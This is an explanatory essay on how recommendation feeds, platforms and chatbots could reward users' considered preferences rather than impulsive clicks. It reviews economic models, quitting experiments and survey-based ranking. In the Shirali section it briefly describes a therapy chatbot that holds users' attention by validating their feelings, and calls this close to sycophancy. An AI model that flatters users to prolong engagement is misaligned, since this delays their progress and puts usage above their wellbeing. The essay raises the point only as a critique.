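# Designing markets that reward what people endorse rather than what they click on impulse

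## Why a click is a poor measure of what people want

People often choose on impulse what they later wish they had left alone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who means to eat a handful of potato chips and eats nearly the whole bowl. Her host concludes that she loves chips and refills it. He may be right, but she may also be hoping he will put the bowl somewhere else. The same problem arises on online platforms, whose operators watch what users do and then serve more of it.

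Social media companies, video sites and many makers of AI products earn money when people use their products, either by selling advertising beside whatever holds attention or by charging per request. They tune their software on what users clicked, watched and approved. This serves users well when their impulses agree with their settled judgments, but when the two conflict, companies make money by serving the impulse. Researchers and companies have tried to change this incentive with approaches including feeds ranked by what users say they value, new rules for dividing donations, subscriptions without advertising, and contracts that pay for results.

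The host inferred what economists call a *revealed preference*, which is a preference that an observer infers from what someone does. A *stated preference* is one that a person reports when asked. A *considered preference* is what a person wants, or is glad to have chosen, after reflection. To *endorse* a choice is to have a considered preference for it. *Engagement* means measured use, such as clicks, likes, replies, messages and time spent. A *ranking algorithm*, the program that decides which items a user sees and in what order, usually relies on engagement, and so on revealed preference.

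Asking people what they want does not automatically reveal a considered preference either. Surveys often ask about *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which someone would give up a service for a set period, and economists ask similar questions about tolerating a nuisance. Sugden's *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005) describes an experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec in which people listened to an annoying sound. The experimenters then asked whether they would hear it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number, so that 356 became $3.56. Next, each person named the lowest payment they would take for more of the noise, knowing that they would really receive the money and hear the noise. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than those below it, even though they all knew where the first sum had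 come from.

### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user with two selves, one impulsive and one forward-looking. She sees posts or videos one at a time. Each item is worth *v* on average to her forward-looking self while her interest lasts, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, she remains interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest, further items are worth nothing to her but still take time.

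The impulsive self responds only to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. The long-run self can choose to leave only when an item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the feed at all, knowing how the session is likely to go.

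A session therefore has a wanted part and an overrun. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each bringing a net gain of *v* − *W*. The overrun lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each costing *W*. Adding them up gives:

expected net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Moreishness lowers the first quantity and raises the second. We can see by how much with an example in which an item is worth 2 while interest lasts and the time it takes is worth 1.

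| Feed | Chance that interest continues (*q*) | Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Improved | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

If a company replaced the plain feed with the moreish one, use would rise by 80 per cent, but the user would get 80 per cent less out of it. If the company switched to the improved feed instead, whose items keep her genuinely interested for longer, use would rise by the same amount. The company cannot tell from session length alone which of these changes it has made.

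As the company increases moreishness, use rises until *p* reaches five sixths, where the user views ten items and gets a net value of zero. If *p* rises any further, she stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with zero net value. This would also explain the puzzling pattern of people using a platform more and more, then deleting their accounts "cold turkey".

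That exit depends on the model's assumption that the long-run self is *sophisticated*, the economists' term for people who foresee their own lapses of self-control or judgment. People who do not foresee them are called *naive*. A naive user would expect only the part of the session she wants, and at a moreishness of 0.9 she would keep opening the feed even though each 14-item session left her worse off by 4. Such users may never close their accounts, so the platform may not get even that final warning.

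Kleinberg and colleagues assume a platform whose operators want only what is good for its users. The problem arises anyway, because the operators can observe how long people stay but not what they get from staying. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to re-rank a feed by the user's past activity would make the same mistake, because they would be working from the same evidence.

Maximising engagement can still serve users under this argument. If no content is very moreish and all of it is of roughly equal value, maximising use comes close to maximising the value users get. Where moreish content is also better, a little more of it helps users before it starts to hurt them. Use can also be a misleading measure when nobody acts on impulse, as when people watch a long series of instructional videos but needed only one short one. The paper suggests that a company could find out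 which situation it is in by surveying people after sessions of different lengths, watching whether the number of visitors falls as sessions grow, or inserting a suggested break and seeing how many leave at once. These proposals come from a model, and no data supports them yet. The model also leaves out habit, which probably matters a good deal. Economists have tried separately to measure how much social media use is unwanted.

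### Teaching the algorithm by refusing

Users might try to solve the problem themselves by ignoring what they do not want to see more of. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how much of a burden this places on them. In the paper's model, a user's deliberate self decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and her impulsive self decides how long she stays. The algorithm estimates what kind of user she is, updates that estimate each time she accepts or refuses a recommendation, and recommends whatever it expects to hold her longest.

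One of Shirali's examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works but also likes a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer's songs 8, but the songs keep her listening twice as long. To make calm music the better choice for the algorithm, she has to turn the songs down more than half the time, and each time she gives up the 8 she would have enjoyed. Refusing that often can be sufficient if enough other listeners share her taste. If the algorithm's estimate leans heavily towards people who really do want the singer, she has to refuse every time. Under Shirali's condition, that is worthwhile only if her planning horizon, counted in interactions, exceeds the better reward divided by the gap between the two rewards, which here is 10/(10 − 8), or 5. A listener with a shorter horizon does better by accepting the songs, and ends up with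 the feed that suits the algorithm.

The condition is hardest to meet where the stakes look smallest. If the songs were worth 9.5 to her, the required horizon would be 20 interactions, so hardly anyone will find small, repeated disappointments worth fighting.

Suppose the service adds a button whose only use is to let a listener show that she does not want a song. She can then tell the algorithm so without giving the songs up entirely, and still play them about half the time. If pressing the button takes almost no effort, the required horizon in the example falls, but only from 5 interactions to about 3. The assumptions behind this result are probably too favorable to the user, since Shirali supposes that she knows exactly what each item is worth to her and that the algorithm has correctly worked out everyone's strategy.

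The same reasoning applies to chatbots. When a service charges per request, the seller's interests conflict with those of an engineer who wants a quick answer, but not with those of a student who benefits from a long conversation. Shirali's more troubling example is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, which delays their progress. This is close to *sycophancy*, an AI system's excessive agreement with, or flattery of, its user.

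### What a price can carry

Charging money may help, since people tend to think harder before paying than before tapping, but how much it helps depends on what they pay for and when. Kleinberg and colleagues leave prices out, but they are easy to add to the table above. If advertisers pay a fixed sum for each item viewed, the moreish feed earns nearly twice as much as the plain one. If visitors instead pay before each visit, the long-run self decides, and would pay up to 5 for the plain feed but no more than 1 for the moreish one, so the plain feed can earn more. This reversal happens only with a sophisticated user, because a naive one would pay up to 5 for either feed.

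Sugden describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day, passing a cabinet of chilled sweet drinks, and buying one, although he normally dislikes them. He supposes he would not have bought it if the cans had been on a lower shelf. The till records the same sale whatever he thinks of it an hour later. A price reflects what the buyer and seller know at the moment of payment, which in this case is that a thirsty man beside that cabinet would pay that amount. The seller can learn his later opinion only if he asks for a refund, never buys another, or has agreed to pay only once the result is known.

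Deciding in advance does not guarantee reflection. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. More of them chose unhealthy snacks in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same.

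Anyone who wants money, attention or the training of an AI system to follow considered preference therefore has five questions to answer:

- What does the arrangement observe?
- When does it observe it?
- Who pays on the strength of that observation?
- Whose judgments does it combine?
- How can people game it?

An ordinary advertising-funded feed records clicks and viewing time during the session. Its ranking algorithm pools the behaviour of all users, so the people who go furthest beyond the time they meant to spend also leave the most data. Publishers can game the system by making items harder to scroll past.

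### Who decides what counts as reflection

Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that the long-run self's preferences are the person's actual ones. Many behavioural economists would justify this by saying that impulsive choices are mistakes. They try to work out what someone would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control, and use that as the measure of her welfare. This is usually called preference purification. *The econ within or the econ above* (2022) calls the resulting preferences "laundered" and notes that economists have no explicit consensus on what those preferences are supposed to be.

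Infante and colleagues think the procedure wrongly assumes that each person has an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In the snack experiment, the workers' choices are inconsistent, but that doesn't show whether the apple or the Mars bar was the error. Calling the reflective self "system 2" does not settle this, because psychologists who divide the mind this way regard the reflective processes as a late evolutionary addition to the automatic ones, and there is no obvious reason why such an addition should have a complete set of preferences of its own. Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter, and give him unlimited knowledge, intelligence and willpower. If knowing everything about the health effects of fruit and the pleasure of cake still does not determine which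 is better for him overall, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is in front, and he has no hidden preference to recover.

Sugden draws a conclusion in favour of markets. He says he values being able to act on wishes like his wish for the sweet drink, however arbitrary they are. He does not claim that the wish itself was considered, only that this judgment about such wishes is, because it survives his thinking about it. On this view, a market that supplies whatever people will pay for does what he wants of it.

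Murray (1998), in *Unconsidered preferences*, objected to moral theories that rest on considered preferences by asking who sets the standard for what counts as considered. If someone other than the agent sets it, she loses her own motive for going along with the result. If she sets it herself, it is hard to say which preferences the standard rules out.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose position Infante and colleagues examine at length, defends purification on the grounds that inattention, short-sightedness and addiction are good reasons to doubt that a choice shows what is good for the chooser. He holds that analysts should therefore reduce the influence of these factors where they can. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replies more bluntly that people are so obviously making errors, and the errors matter so much, that nobody needs to wait for a definition of error, as Sugden paraphrases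 him in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* (2021). Sugden found this reply frustrating, with some reason, since he had asked for a definition.

Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees that it is implausible to credit people with a full set of hidden, consistent preferences, but defends a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that doesn't require them. The method first discards only clear mistakes, as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth turns down a mince pie because he thinks it contains meat. Among the remaining choices, it counts one option as better than another only if the person never picks the second when the first is available. If he picks chocolate or bananas depending on where they are placed, the method ranks neither above the other. Sugden replied that even a person's sense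 of what matters to her may shift with momentary cues, and that separating mistakes from other choices again relies on an idealised reasoner.

Sugden seems right that a judgment does not gain authority merely by coming later or more slowly. But his argument allows an exception that covers much of what people complain about online. He accepts that people may disavow some of their own preferences, as when they support laws that keep people from making serious long-term decisions while drunk. He thinks such cases are rare, but that is a claim about how people feel, and researchers can check it. Some platforms let users add break reminders to their own feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if more people turn these on as a company tunes its feed for engagement, the company can infer that it is increasing use while making users worse off. It learns this from users' own decisions, without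 having to purify anyone's preferences.

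## What people would pay to quit social media

People who don't endorse some of their screen time should be willing to give something up to prevent it. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in 2020 on about 2,000 American adults recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads (*Digital Addiction*, 2021). Each participant installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants averaged 153 minutes a day across all six.

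For three weeks, the economists offered a random quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut their use below a personal benchmark. Separately, they let a random 60 per cent set a daily time limit on each app. A new limit took effect only the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Setting limits was optional and unpaid.

### Telling habit from lack of self-control

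Economists say a person has a habit when using an app today makes them want to use it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem when they use it more than they would have chosen in advance. Habits can be harmless, since people are glad of many of them, and someone with only a habit has no reason to restrict tomorrow's use. A person who had a self-control problem but no habit would use the app less while offered a bonus for doing so, then return to their old level as soon as the bonus ended.

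Allcott and colleagues found signs of both. The bonus cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. People who had received it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks, and 78 per cent of those who had the feature kept binding limits into the final weeks. They turned down an average of $4.20 in cash to keep the feature for three weeks.

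To estimate how much use comes from self-control problems, the economists measure temptation as the extra money an hour of use seems worth in the moment, compared with beforehand. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, and the limits at first cut it by 24. If demand is linear, temptation is worth about 24/56 of $2.50, or $1.09 an hour. Habit adds to the effect of temptation. An extra minute a day in one three-week period directly causes about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next, 0.10 in the one after, and 0.49 across all later periods. Those minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the long-run effect is 24/(1 − 0.49), or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent of all use.

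The economists observed only about half of that figure directly. Their model also implies that limits should work better over time as the habit fades, but the effect shrank slightly. But they assumed that the limits removed temptation entirely, and many people extended their limits, so the estimate is probably too low. I would put more weight on the 16 per cent, though about half the time saved went to other apps on the same phone.

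Most participants partly foresaw the problem. Those with neither the bonus nor the limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, even just after a reminder of how much they had been using the apps. In the model, this means they foresaw about three quarters of their temptation. Participants also foresaw habit, but hardly acted on it. Those offered the bonus knew about it three weeks ahead, and cutting down early would have made it easier to earn, yet they made only about 12 per cent of the advance reduction that full foresight would imply.

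The overuse costs each person little. *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), puts the loss at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. It compares this with estimates that a single platform is worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year to its American users. People spend many unwanted minutes on social media, but their response to $2.50 an hour suggests they do not value those minutes highly. Someone can therefore spend far too long on an app and still be better off for having it. But estimates of this kind value each person's use while everyone else keeps using the platform as before.

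### Leaving alone and leaving together

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to quit TikTok or Instagram on their own, and how much they would pay for everyone to quit. The researchers told students that a computer would draw a sum of money, and that a randomly chosen student would be paid that sum to quit for four weeks if their answers showed they would accept it. Students had reason to answer truthfully, because asking for too much could lose them an offer worth taking, and asking for too little could leave them quitting for less than it was worth to them.

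For the collective choice, the researchers said that if they recruited two thirds of the students at a university, they might let one student decide whether all participants would quit. They would pay the others what each had asked for. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these average answers from current users:

| Four weeks without the platform | TikTok | Instagram |
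|---|---|---|
| Quitting alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| Quitting when the researchers ask other participants to quit too | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| All participants quitting together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first and last rows fit together if a campus without TikTok counts as zero. With everyone on TikTok, the average user is at −$24. If she quit by herself, she would lose the videos and be the only person who hadn't seen them. She would need $55 to make up for that, so quitting alone would put her at −$79, which is why she stays. An economist who added up the individual prices of 100 such students would credit TikTok with $5,500 of benefit over the four weeks, even though, by their own valuation, its presence costs them $2,400.

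This can happen even if everyone has perfect self-control. A student may endorse her decision to stay, given that her friends are staying, and still prefer, on reflection, that they all leave. Her use of the app doesn't reveal that preference. Among users who would rather the platform did not exist, 40 per cent on TikTok and 76 per cent on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. A company can exploit this fear by making things worse for non-users. Bursztyn and colleagues note that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without accounts.

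When the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, the collective value stayed positive, so the students were not simply expressing dislike of phones or technology companies.

The TikTok result is more secure than the Instagram one. The working-paper version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports main samples of 291 TikTok users and 230 Instagram users, and only 46 per cent of the Instagram users approached agreed to take part. Of those who refused, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of users in the published results. The average value for Instagram was only −$6, so a sample that included more of the refusers might have produced a positive average. Students may also fear missing out more than older adults do.

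Students thought there was about a 45 per cent chance that the researchers would recruit enough people for a collective shutdown. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform more negatively, so doubt may have made the average less negative. The random starting offers, from $0 to $200, may have influenced the sums, as the social security numbers did in the noise experiment. This is less of a concern for whether the collective value was positive or negative, because that part began with a choice involving no payment.

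When no money was at stake, users' answers pointed the same way but less consistently. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, but 60 per cent gave it a negative value when money was at stake. For Instagram, 57 per cent said they would prefer a world without it, and 46 per cent gave it a negative value. The questions differ, since losing a platform on one campus for a month is a smaller change than losing it everywhere for good. Still, people do not seem to exaggerate their dislike of a platform just because no money is at stake.

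### How people feel after quitting

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on quitting, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 American election. The researchers paid a random 27 per cent to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest to stay off for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. An effect of this size is like 4 people in every 100 feeling happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

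People who left Facebook moved about three quarters of the time they saved to other apps, and those who left Instagram moved all of it. The experiment therefore mostly compares using one app with using another. Fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited took part, and they had to be willing to quit for $25 a week, which excluded anyone who wanted more.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations and led people to see more of others in person, but had no significant effect on their emotional state. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some asked friends or colleagues for help when they went without it. Someone deciding whether to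 ask ChatGPT a question is unlikely to think about the conversation it replaces. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the break, although only about three quarters of the long-break group and two thirds of the other group were still responding.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that people who quit social media for a trial still live among people who use it. In the TikTok example, the trials compare using the app while others do (−$24) with quitting alone (−$79), but they never test what happens when everyone quits ($0). The trials also last only weeks, and the participants have often used the platforms for years. A teenager who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing so during a three-week break. Small effects in these trials are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a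 whole school quit or had never joined.

### Whether a price shows endorsement

Students want $55 to stop using TikTok, yet people who quit Facebook feel slightly better. The people and platforms differ, but the contrast raises doubt about what the $55 measures. This may be partly because people want more from a platform than a good mood, such as news or contact with friends. The $55 may also reflect things they want but would not endorse.

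The payment a user agrees in advance to accept for quitting an app is better evidence of her considered preferences than a tap, though a naive user will base the amount on shorter sessions than she will actually have. Habit can also raise the amount, because a heavy user may want compensation for an unpleasant first few weeks without the app. Researchers can't detect either effect from the amount alone.

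It helps to also ask the same people what they would give up for a limit, because their willingness to accept money to quit shows only that they want the app, not whether they want to use it less. In *Digital Addiction*, people who valued the limits more also tended to report more signs of addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. Someone who wants $55 to quit and would also pay $4.20 for a limit is consistent if she wants the app but wants to use it less.

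### Why few people buy limits

Only 5 per cent of Allcott and colleagues' original sample already used an app to limit their phone use. When the economists offered limits, 89 per cent of those who could set one did. Much of the difference probably comes from how they made the offer. Their surveys asked people how much they would ideally use each app, then walked them through setting limits to match. Phones usually keep such tools deep in a settings menu and let people override them immediately.

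The sums are also small. An average of $4.20 for three weeks is 20 cents a day, and 42 per cent of participants would give up no money. Few people will look for a product worth that little to them, especially if they can get around it by using a laptop. Social media companies could offer limits at the right moment, but they earn money from the time that limits would remove.

A personal limit also does nothing about fear of missing out, because everyone else stays online. Many of the students wanted a limit on the whole group, which none of them could buy alone. Some American parents have arranged one through Wait Until 8th, a pledge to withhold smartphones until the end of eighth grade. The pledge takes effect only when ten families in the same school grade have signed. Some of the researchers who ran the TikTok experiment have founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other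 firms to encourage groups to take breaks from social media together. They say it is unclear whether such schemes will spread.

The difficulty with individual limits is making them firm enough to work without driving people to abandon them. Allcott and colleagues randomly assigned participants a wait of zero to 20 minutes before they could extend a limit, and barred some from extending it. They reason that if temptation fades quickly, even a two-minute wait lets people decide with a clearer head and still use the app when they need it. They have not yet published how the delays compared.

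## Ranking feeds by what users say they value

A time limit changes how long people spend on a feed but not what they see there. The company running the feed could also ask people which posts they value and rank those higher. This is worth doing only if people's answers differ from what their clicks suggest. Researchers long found that difference hard to establish. They knew that angry, partisan posts attracted more engagement, but users might have been following such accounts on purpose.

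### What Twitter's algorithm chose

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with tweets from accounts that users had chosen to follow. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users of the site, now called X. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed each person both sets in random order and asked about every tweet, including how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

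The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Across all topics, the algorithm's tweets also made readers feel angrier, by 0.27, and slightly more anxious, sad and happy. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06. But they liked its political tweets less than the newest ones, by 0.18, even though Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm ranks their feed.

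Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, −1 if the user didn't and 0 if the user was indifferent, and kept the top ten. The tweets in these feeds were happier, less angry and less partisan than those in the algorithm's feeds. But the improvement came mainly from removing tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feeds, and users felt no better about their political opponents.

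Because there were only three possible answers, many tweets tied. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile and no longer leaned further towards the reader's own side. Another remedy is to count approval from people who usually disagree with each other, as Community Notes does.

The findings about what the algorithm amplified are firmer than those about the third feed. Milli and colleagues published their hypotheses about the algorithm in advance, but the re-ranking was exploratory. It also drew on a tiny pool of tweets, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement. A platform choosing among thousands of tweets might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. Some of the improvement in mood also comes from the study's design, because the same people supplied both the ranking and the reports of how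 each tweet made them feel.

A later study found a similar mismatch without asking about individual posts. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes how Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's algorithmic feed with posts from the accounts that user followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with the user's values, probably because people often reply to what offends them and X weights replies heavily.

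The team has also built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by its user's stated values. It needs only one questionnaire, however many posts there are. Epstein warns that the resulting feeds could merely echo people's tastes, which is close to what happened in Milli and colleagues' third feed.

### What better recommendations cost in clicks

Neither study shows how people respond to recommendations that follow their stated preferences. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues tested this with news articles in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used these ratings to train models to predict both kinds of preference for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

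In the main experiment, 6,488 new people reacted to the 42 articles, and each then received a recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article the models predicted they would most want to read, some got the one the models predicted they would ideally most want to read, and a control group got a random article. For example, the ideal-preference model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual-preference model was more likely to suggest a paternity scandal.

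The comparison that matters covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendations differed. When the researchers offered a choice between the recommended article and a random one, 52 per cent took the recommendation based on actual preference and 40 per cent the one based on ideal preference. Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen:

| Average rating, on a seven-point scale | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
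|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People who received the ideal-preference recommendation also said they would pay about 19 per cent more per month for the service.

This trade would be a bad one for a company that sells advertising. Clicks fall from 52 to 40, a loss of 23 per cent, and the company would need 30 per cent more visits to make up for it. A rise of 0.18 points in people's stated intention to return gives no reason to expect an increase that large. A subscription service could do better, because it could charge for what people think the service is worth. But nobody in the experiment paid anything or had the chance to come back, and each person saw only one recommendation.

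### From a few answers to a score for every post

YouTube turned to surveys after trying clicks and watch time. The company's *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) describes a viewer who wants Wimbledon highlights but keeps clicking on videos of fans talking about the match. To stop counting those clicks as successes, YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. But watch time also included hours that people later regretted. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime".

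Arab News reported in 2017 that the company was surveying nearly 10 per cent of its users. One version of the survey asked people to rate a video they had watched in the past week on a scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". An answer given days later is better evidence of a considered preference than a tap during the video, because the viewer has had time to regret watching it.

Facebook began using surveys in 2019 to find links that were worth people's time, and extended them to photos and videos that August, according to its *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019). Facebook asked people, "Is this post worth your time?" In *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*, Gupta (2021) announced tests of further questions, such as whether a post was inspirational.

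People answer such questions about only a tiny share of what they see, so platforms train a model to predict the rest:

1. The platform asks a random sample of users about particular posts or videos.
2. It stores each answer together with what it already knows about the user and the item, such as the topic and the user's past viewing.
3. A learning program finds the patterns in this information that best predict the answers. Engineers hold back some answers to check its predictions.
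4. The finished model estimates how each user would answer about every item that the platform might show.

The second step can use the platform's existing predictions of engagement. Meta (2026) does this in the "Perception Layer" of its ranking system for Reels, Facebook's short videos. The model then needs fewer answers, because it only has to learn how engagement relates to people's judgments. It might learn, for example, that a long view usually means approval if the person then shares the video, but not if they were watching at 2 a.m.

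The platform can then combine the two predictions. In the simplest version:

score = (1 − *w*) × *E* + *w* × *S*

Here *E* is the predicted chance that the user will engage with the item, *S* is the predicted chance that she would call it worth her time, and *w* is the weight the company gives to her judgment. Suppose a gossip item has an *E* of 0.30 and an *S* of 0.50, while an explainer has an *E* of 0.20 and an *S* of 0.60. The gossip item ranks higher when *w* is below one half, and the explainer ranks higher when *w* is above it.

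Survey answers are hard to predict, which increases the required weight. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop whose 18 participants represented seven large platforms, among others. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual items. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained about 4 per cent of the variation. A properly calibrated model with so little predictive power keeps its predictions close to the average. If it scored the gossip 0.54 and the explainer 0.56, *w* would have to exceed five sixths for the explainer to rank first.

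Models have probably improved since then. Meta asks Reels users "How well does this video match your interests?" on a five-point scale (PPC Land, *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model*, 2026). Meta reports that precision, the share of videos flagged as a true interest that really were one, rose from 48.3 per cent with the older signals to 63.2 per cent with the survey model (Lakhani, *Meta's New Reels Algorithm Prioritises "True Interest" Over Engagement*, 2026).

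A platform that announces a user survey reveals little about how much the answers affect its ranking. Arab News noted in 2017 that YouTube's chief goal was still to maximize viewing time. Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, has argued that YouTube continues to put engagement ahead of well-being despite its talk of satisfaction. Outsiders cannot tell whether that is true without knowing how much weight YouTube gives to survey answers and to engagement.

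### Recommendations that people turn down

Even if a platform knew exactly what people valued, putting those items first might not help them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) gives the example of a co-author who chose *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first Netflix DVD rental and returned it unwatched four months later. The co-author eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight, with fewer other things to do.

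Anwar and colleagues model each item as having two qualities for each user. *Enrichment* is the value she gets from it, and *temptation* is its immediate pull. She picks the option with the highest weighted average of the two, and her options include activities off the platform. When she rates an item afterwards, she also averages the two but gives enrichment more weight. A rating is therefore better evidence than a click of what she values, though temptation still affects it.

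The table applies this to a user who gives enrichment a weight of one quarter when choosing and three quarters when rating. The numbers are invented.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score when choosing | Score when rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Popular science video | 6 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 8 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Scrolling through another app | 1 | 6 | 4.75 | |
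| Studying for an exam | 12 | 2 | 4.5 | |

Suppose her alternative on a free evening is another app. A platform that ranks by clicks offers the cat video, which she watches for an enrichment of 2. A platform that ranks by ratings offers the documentary, but she scrolls through the other app instead and gets 1. If the platform offered only the popular science video, she would watch it and get 6. If it offered the cat video as well, she would choose that and get 2.

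Anwar and colleagues prove that the best policy is always to recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user would do if she refused it. The night before an exam, for example, the best recommendation is the documentary, because she will turn it down and study. No advertiser will pay for this outcome, since the platform loses the user to a better activity.

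A platform could estimate both qualities by comparing people's choices with their ratings, since temptation affects choices more than ratings. It would also have to ask people how worthwhile their alternatives are. In simulations, this approach beat ranking by clicks or by ratings alone, but the simulated users behaved exactly as the model assumes. Anwar and colleagues also tested it on real film ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films people had been offered. The model suits YouTube or Netflix better than a social feed, where people have often consumed a post before they decide whether they want it.

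### When asking people pays

Platforms have good commercial reasons for predicting engagement. Cunningham and colleagues report that when Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over three months. To be commercially worthwhile, a survey signal therefore has to make up for any lost clicks by bringing people back more often or keeping them from leaving.

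That kind of benefit may take months to appear. When YouTube demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than that of comparable users without the change. Facebook ran a similar test in reverse with a *holdout group*, users whom a company randomly excludes from a product change to measure its effect. Facebook removed several quality measures from these users' ranking, most importantly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, but after two years they were less active.

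Companies typically run experiments for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch a feature, so a company that relies on these experiments could reject changes that would have made it money.

Both of those tests concerned quality scores, which are the same for every viewer. For surveys, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence in 2024, although several platforms told them that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) has since reported large randomized tests of a model trained on a survey about individual items, which a social media platform used to adjust scores in the final stage of its ranking. The model increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) also reports gains in engagement,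 retention and satisfaction.

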